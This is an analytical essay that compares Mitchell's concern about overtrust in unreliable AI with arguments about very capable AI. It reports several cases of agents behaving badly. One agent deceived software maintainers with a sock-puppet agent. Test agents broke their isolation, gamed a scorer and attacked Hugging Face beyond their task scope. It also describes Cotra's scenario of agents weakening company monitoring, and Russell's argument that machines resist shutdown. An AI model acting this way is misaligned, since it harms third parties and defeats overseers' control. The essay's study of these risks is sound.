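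She has also become less certain about which of AI's dangers is most pressing. In 2018 she named overtrust without hesitation. She told Riley that people in the field disagree about which risks to focus on and how soon human-level AI might come, and that this shows "how uncertain things are". At the end of her Yale Review essay, she lists AI's "most pressing dangers" among the things that researchers, including her, still find very hard to assess.

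## If unreliable AI is dangerous, is very capable AI less of a worry?

Mitchell worries more about overtrust than superintelligence, but that ranking doesn't follow from her evidence, which concerns only weak machines. The fact that weak machines can be dangerous doesn't show that very capable ones would be safe. Three further premises could support the ranking.

One possible reason to worry less about very capable AI is that it is still far off. In February 2021, Mitchell debated Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast. The motion called the quest for true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). The Computing Community Consortium, a computing research body on whose council Mitchell sat, quotes her reply that superintelligence is not such a risk in the short term "since we are far from reaching that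 stage". She thought people should worry about surveillance, racial and gender bias, and untrustworthy systems instead. Distance could justify her priorities in 2021, but anyone who relies on this argument has to check it again whenever AI improves.

Another argument is that fear of superintelligence distracts governments from harm that AI is already doing. If so, governments may do better to talk about superintelligence less, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous. The argument also needs evidence that one worry crowds out the other, since a government alarmed about either might start to regulate both.

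The last of the three premises is incoherence, the idea that the feared machine could not exist. Mitchell thinks a machine that is brilliant but has no common sense could not exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", have a related view. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, quotes them describing superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Only this premise could remove the danger for good, so most of the argument with Russell is about it.

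### Russell's reply

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell traces the danger to what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out. A weak machine with a faulty objective does limited harm, but a very capable one can pursue that objective on a global scale.

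On this view, skill and goals are separate. Russell's example is a self-driving car that will go to any address its passenger enters. Making it a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. He also argues that a machine with no fear of death would still resist being switched off if it worked out that it couldn't achieve its objective once it was off.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made an objection much like Mitchell's. He said a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell answers that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well, but that if its objective leaves them out, they are "none of its concern".

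That is a good answer if the machine pursues only a fixed objective. Today's language models fit this description only partly. Developers train them on human writing and then reward some answers over others, so nobody writes down a final goal, and a model may learn something different from what the reward was meant to teach. Russell's account therefore describes these models less accurately, but that doesn't make them less worrying, because a goal that nobody wrote down is harder to check.

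Russell also replies to the premise that very capable AI is far off. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. We wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because we can't say in advance how long a solution would take. If it took thirty years, thirty years' warning would leave no time to spare. In the 2021 debate, Russell said we don't know when the threat from AI will arrive or how long a solution will take.

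However, astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while people disagree about whether AI poses such a threat at all. The argument shows that a distant threat can need immediate work, but not that AI is one.

### Does competence bring common sense with it?

In the debate, Mitchell repeated her view that general intelligence requires common sense. She said a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so we would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman.

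*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an independent researcher's reflections on the debate, concludes that the two meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. If that is right, adopting Mitchell's definition would not make anyone safer, because a machine that didn't count as intelligent could still be powerful and unhelpful.

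But Mitchell's answer also includes the prediction that no machine will become so competent without acquiring common sense. We can partly test this on existing systems that pursue goals and are good at some things and bad at others. KataGo plays Go better than any professional, yet it lost to a trick that a beginner could learn to recognise. Mitchell can fairly reply that Go is a narrow game and she meant general competence.

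Russell's example of chimpanzees suggests that a machine could be worse than people at many things and still get its way. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for strings of digits, but they survive only because we let them. A machine might likewise have power over us if it was better at the things that determine who is in control. The uneven abilities of today's AI are therefore reassuring only if those things are among its weaknesses.

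AI agents are a better test than Go, because they have to deal with people as well as rules. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports a case that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a lecture that November. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude published malicious code to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and support its request.

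This is a second-hand account of one test, but it bears directly on Mitchell's prediction. Inventing a supporter to put pressure on someone takes some of the social knowledge that she counts as common sense. The agent used that knowledge to deceive, so knowing how people think evidently did not make it respect what they wanted.

### The agents that broke out of a test

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, on a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them managed to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

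Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they set out to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out more about the scorer. (Words like "assumed" describe only what the agents wrote in their reasoning.) As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

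Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about a scorer. A better understanding of the scorer would probably have prevented the break-in without making the agents more honest, since they would probably have cheated quietly instead.

Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack was outside the scope of their task and not what OpenAI wanted, and still joined in. This is strong evidence that a system can understand its instructions without respecting them. But these agents were chasing a score in a test, and they may behave differently when working for a customer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

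Capability was part of the cause, because less capable agents could not have done it. Together, the agents achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments so that the others could learn something.

Trust is harder to assess. OpenAI overtrusted the barriers around the agents it was testing, whereas a lawyer who relies on a chatbot's citations overtrusts the chatbot itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agents also got into an outside company's systems, where a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet. A reader of one investigator's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no outside connection. That would have prevented the break-in, whether the agents understood too little or could do too much. Of the three explanations, excessive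 autonomy therefore suggests the most direct remedy and is the closest to Mitchell's warning.

The investigators had to trust AI too. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They also say their data missed a small part of the activity.

People disagree about how alarming the incident was. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident", which usually means a failure that should be expected occasionally in any complicated, tightly connected system. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives her personal view that it was a "major warning shot". Compared with the cases of agents cheating on tests that she had known of six months earlier, she felt this one was more than halfway to a full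 AI takeover.

Cotra thinks AI agents may soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. As the company gave AI more and more of its work, the agents could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. Eventually governments and armies might depend on systems the agents secretly controlled. This is speculation, and each step might fail. But several steps require people to hand over work and stop checking it, which is what Mitchell warned about in 2018. Overtrust is one way very capable AI becomes dangerous in this scenario, so it makes little sense to rank one danger above the other.

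OpenAI has since reported, in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test. The more capable model behaved better, as Mitchell would expect. But OpenAI credits changes to its training, from the choice of data to the way it graded the model's work, so the improvement did not simply come with greater ability.

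### The network that models broke into on request

In December the UK AI Security Institute published a result that involved no disobedience. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked AI models to break into it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security firm's help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

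| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute's staff had not planted a way in. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. According to Constantin, the new models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

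This is very different from the brittle AI in Mitchell's op-ed. The models worked out how to deal with an unfamiliar network. The result doesn't show that they understand networks as an engineer does, but any lack of humanlike understanding did not make them fail.

Nobody trusted the models too much here either. The institute asked them to break in, and they did so inside a simulation. The danger comes from the models' capability, because someone with bad intentions could ask for the same thing. A reliable model would help that person more than an unreliable one would. If the models had failed on half their attempts, potential victims would have been a little safer.

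The test did make hacking easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public couldn't count on any of this when attacking a real company.

In March 2025, more than a year before either Astra model came out, Narayanan was calm about AI hacking. He told Mitchell's audience that automated tools had surpassed people at finding software flaws 10 or 20 years earlier, and that they had often helped defenders more than attackers. He thought the question was whether AI changes the balance between the two, and in many cases it didn't seem to. That is still a good question. A test without defenders can't measure the balance, but breaking into a whole network without help is a much bigger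 step than finding a flaw, and $168 is a low price for it.

### A takeover within three years, or change over decades?

In November 2026, between these two cases, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

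Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. If AI development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip". He puts the chance for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

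The two figures are consistent only if the annual risk grows. A steady 10 per cent a year would add up to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, over three years. To reach 50 per cent after a first year at 10 per cent, the risk in each of the next two years would have to be about 25 per cent. Christiano said that much of the risk comes later. But the 50 per cent figure applies to the fastest possible development, and the 10 per cent figure may not, so the comparison is rough. Both figures are his personal judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

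The definition of takeover is more useful than the numbers. It requires only systems that pursue goals and that nobody can stop, not a machine wiser or more socially skilled than people. Mitchell's argument that a superintelligence without common sense is incoherent therefore doesn't apply, because systems with large gaps in their abilities could carry out such a takeover.

Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, said that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that we don't know how to keep it under control. According to Field, he thinks the main difficulty is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Russell makes the same point. Hinton also compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

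Narayanan suggested to Mitchell in 2025 that such warnings are common inside the field partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into it. He added that this doesn't make them wrong. But it makes a poll of AI researchers weaker evidence than it looks.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their own view in April 2025. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they put AI in the same class as electricity, the car and the internet. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Companies can release a new model in months, but hospitals, courts and factories take far longer to change how they work. On catastrophic risks, he writes that "we have work to do but we're on track".

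Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will disappear by 2030, but a weaker reason to think a catastrophe would unfold slowly. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break into it, and Cotra's scenario begins inside the AI companies, which adopt new models first. Still, the July agents depended on computers, connections and running time that people had given them. That dependence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on human control, though the incident also shows how easily people can lose control for a few days.

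Their forecast is also more compatible with Christiano's than it seems. They present it as the median outcome, so they think a more extreme outcome is about as likely as a less extreme one. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the most likely future and still think that a 10 per cent risk of takeover justifies a great deal of effort.

### Precautions for both dangers

Narayanan and Kapoor have found some agreement with the camp behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. In their joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), the two camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence in a demanding sense) arrives. They disagree about whether and when that will happen.

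According to an abstract of the essay, Kapoor (2025) and his co-authors want to prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring. They also want developers to be more open, independent auditors to check developers' work, and governments to track progress. These measures don't depend on which camp is right.

Researchers have proposed other measures that would serve both purposes. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper on AI agents that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote suggests measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Two agents might each complete 90 tasks out of 100, for example. If one fails at the same ten every day, its users soon learn to do those themselves, but if the other fails at a different ten each time, its users never know which results to check. After the July incident, METR called on AI companies to log misbehaviour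 systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| Precaution | Against overtrust in unreliable AI | Against very capable AI with the wrong goals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI from running critical systems alone | Limits the damage from a mistake | Makes it harder for AI to gain control |
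| Restrict what agents can reach | Contains errors and prompt injection | Contains attempts to break out |
| Measure reliability separately | Shows people what to check | Shows how often a model exceeds its instructions |
| Investigate incidents independently | Makes failures public | May reveal what training has really taught a model |

Mitchell would probably accept the measures on this list. In her conversation with Narayanan, she agreed with his comparison of AI today to the car industry before independent safety tests. Anyone who accepts her warning about trust has a reason to support most of these measures, whether or not they accept any forecast about superintelligence.

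The agreement ends when a precaution would slow AI down. Christiano said of the companies' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now". In his slides, Narayanan recommends that policymakers "improve resilience, promote diffusion", which means helping society withstand shocks and useful AI spread. He and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A halt could, for example, delay a medical tool that would have saved lives.

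Conversely, if Christiano is right, spreading AI quickly will make people depend on it just before it becomes dangerous. oliviahelens, who wrote the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Since a government can't know in advance who is right, it has to compare the harm from an unnecessary halt with the harm from a disaster it failed to prevent, and weigh each by its probability. Showing that people overtrust chatbots doesn't help much with that comparison.

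Mitchell's own remedy, a return to the study of intelligence, raises a similar conflict because, if it worked, it would make AI both less brittle and more capable. Her research programme would reduce both dangers if she is right that good values develop along with understanding. But if Russell is right that they don't, its success would remove some of the blunders that still limit what a machine with the wrong goals can do.
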